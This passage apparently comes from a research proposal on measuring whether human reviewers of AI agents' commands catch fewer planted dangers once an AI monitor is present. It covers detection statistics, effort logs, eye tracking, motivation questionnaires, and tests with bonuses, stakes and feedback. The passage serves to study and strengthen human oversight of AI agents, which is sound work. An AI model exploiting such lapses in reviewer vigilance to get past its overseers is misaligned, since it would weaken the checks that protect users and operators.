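Ninety people per group is enough to detect the fall in hits but not to explain it fully. In one four-week period, with one missed danger and five harmless look-alikes per person, the margin of error on the difference in *d*′ would be about ±0.5, which is larger than the change of 0.22 in the invented example. The margin for the criterion is half that, so the trial could show that reviewers had become more reluctant to object, but not that they recognised danger as well as before. Likewise, the hospital study's rates imply a *d*′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory, but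 with only 50 cancers that gap could easily be chance.

### Effort, and what it looks like from outside

The review software can record how long a reviewer spends on each command, which files and logs they open, and which tests they run. These records can't replace measuring whether the reviewer detects problems.

The time people spend checking has had no consistent relation across studies to how well they catch errors, though it is the most tempting measure. The programmers who judged an agent's code spent longer on the defects they caught, whereas people who checked circuit boards after a robot took as long as people who inspected alone and still found fewer defects. Officers in the four-month airport study sped up as a session went on, whatever their workload, but their hit rate fell only when the workload was high. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents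 Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

A better log would include only evidence that could have exposed the planted danger. For a command that deletes too much, listing the folders it would affect might qualify, but reopening the task description would not.

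*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. Someone who never overrules a monitor with a known error rate is not really reviewing. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In the trial, the visible-verdict group could do this for a small random sample of commands. If their first judgments were as good as the control group's but they changed them to match the monitor, the problem would be deference. If their first judgments were already worse, they would be searching less well. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) plans a similar test with 50 students who review research papers. After locking in their own reviews, the students will either receive AI feedback or keep working alone for the same length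 of time, so that extra time cannot explain any gain.

Self-reports are much more useful for comparisons within a person than between people. The programmers were often confident about code whose defects they had missed, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat informative. Dissanayake and colleagues found that sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught it. People who generally gave higher ratings did not generally check more, so the trial should compare each reviewer's answers with their own baseline rather than with other reviewers' answers.

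Eye tracking can distinguish a reviewer who never looked at the dangerous part of a command from one who looked but did not take it in. Researchers have used it this way in baggage screening, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. General measures of eye movement, such as the number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute, are less helpful. In Dissanayake's study, successful tasks had fewer fixations per minute than failed ones across all the programmers, but more among the 16 who had one success and one failure.

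Heart and breathing signals from a watch were no better a guide to success, but they showed arousal declining gradually over the session. People were probably settling in, but a company could mistake the decline for a loss of interest. Cymek and colleagues suggest using EEG to measure whether people who search after a robot has done so put in less mental effort. Even a good measure of mental effort would not show why it had dropped. Wearing sensors for nine months would also make reviewers feel watched, so the organiser should use them only in a few short sessions with volunteers.

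### Asking about motivation without measuring something else

The questions Neal and Griffin used to measure safety motivation in their hospital study need new wording for AI review. They should be about preventing harm, and a separate question should cover the value of routine checking. A reviewer who works with a good AI monitor could reasonably believe that carefully checking every command isn't worth the effort and still care about safety as much as ever.

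| What it measures | Possible statement, rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
|---|---|
| Value placed on safety | Preventing harm from our agents matters to me |
| Willingness to make an effort | I would give up time to prevent harm from our agents |
| Psychological ownership | Preventing harm from our agents is my own concern |
| Psychological ownership, reversed | Preventing harm from our agents is mainly somebody else's concern |
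| Value of routine checking, scored separately | Reading every command carefully is worth the time |

Reviewers would answer the questions at baseline, halfway through the monitored phase, at its end and after the withdrawal. Outside researchers should collect the answers, because few people will tell their manager that they see safety as someone else's concern.

Voluntary acts are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. Curcuruto, Parker and Griffin (2019) show in *Proactivity Toward Workplace Safety Improvement* that researchers can count such acts independently. They asked 86 middle managers how often they tried to bring about safety improvements. The managers' answers predicted their scores six months later on an index that combined the suggestions they made and the near misses they analysed. Their answers about following the rules instead predicted the reporting that regulations require.

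In another study, of 188 chemical workers, Curcuruto and colleagues found that only what they call proactive motivation predicted attempts to improve safety. This motivation combines psychological ownership, felt responsibility, confidence in one's ability to change things and attention to future problems. Compliance was associated with attachment to the company and scrupulousness. If an AI monitor weakens workers' sense of ownership, they should make fewer safety proposals but complete as many checklists as before.

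The trial would count how often reviewers report problems that the monitor does not cover, challenge the monitor itself, and propose better checks. Assessors who do not know which group a reviewer is in would judge which reports, challenges and proposals count. The number of challenges cannot be compared with the control group's, because that group has no monitor.

Raw counts of reports would also mislead if one group encountered more problems than another. To prevent this, the organiser can plant the same problems worth reporting in every group's work, in addition to planted errors. For example, an agent could keep re-creating a deleted file, which no rule requires the reviewer to mention. If 30% of the control group reported it and only 15% of a monitored group did, about 120 reviewers per group would be enough to detect the difference at the 5% significance level.

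### Finding out what brings detection back

If the monitored groups catch fewer errors, the next step is to change one condition at a time and see whether detection recovers. These changes would disturb the withdrawal phase, so they should be tested on a separate set of reviewers who have worked for the same 24 weeks in the same three groups. Each change would last a week, and the changes would come in random order with normal weeks between them.

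A break before the planted error tests for fatigue, and a new layout for the approval screen tests for habit, but these changes would reveal little about motivation. A reward and a change in stakes would be more informative. In one week, reviewers earn a bonus for every verified catch. In another, the agents work on systems where a mistake would hurt customers, and the reviewers know it. The organiser would need to vary the assignments, not just their description, so that what reviewers are told is true. The planted commands should be equally hard to recognise in both weeks.

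| | Higher stakes restore detection | Higher stakes make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **A bonus restores detection** | Reviewers still care about harm, but routine checks did not seem worth the effort | Reviewers can do better and will do it for money, but not to prevent harm |
| **A bonus makes no difference** | Reviewers care about harm, and the bonus was too small or unwelcome | Trying harder does not help, which points to fatigue, habit or lack of skill |

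Only the top-right combination is good evidence of weak safety motivation. It would be evidence that the monitor is the cause only if the control group responded more strongly to the stakes. If both groups ignored the stakes equally, the job or the company would be a more likely cause.

A sharper test of rational economy is to tell reviewers how common errors are and what each check costs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did this with an AI reviewer that looked for wrong figures in financial drafts. In nearly every review, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near the break-even point, where the expected benefit of checking equalled its cost. The study provides no direct evidence about people, but the same method could be used with them. Human reviewers who are economising should also start checking near the break-even point, while tired ones should miss errors on both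 sides of it.

In the same experiment, the mean number of checks followed a smooth curve that no single review followed. A gentle decline in the average for a group of human reviewers could likewise mean that everyone reads slightly less, or that a few people have stopped reading. These problems need different remedies, so the organiser should look at each reviewer's log as well as the group's average.

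Feedback can both motivate and teach, so the experiment needs two versions of it. A private score with no details gives reviewers a reason to try harder without telling them what to look for. If the score restores detection, they were probably loafing. A list of dangers that the monitor has missed, with no personal score, corrects an inflated belief about the monitor. If the list restores detection, that belief explained much of the decline, although the examples may also have taught reviewers to recognise similar commands. Testing reviewers on planted errors of a different kind from those on the list would help separate the two explanations.

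The causes can also act together. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes an experiment that varied time pressure, automated help and how often people expected a target, to learn how these combine. A reviewer may be tired by four in the afternoon and also care less than they did in the spring. A break would then reverse part of the drop in detection, and the organiser would have to test how rested reviewers respond to stakes to find out what explains the remaining drop.
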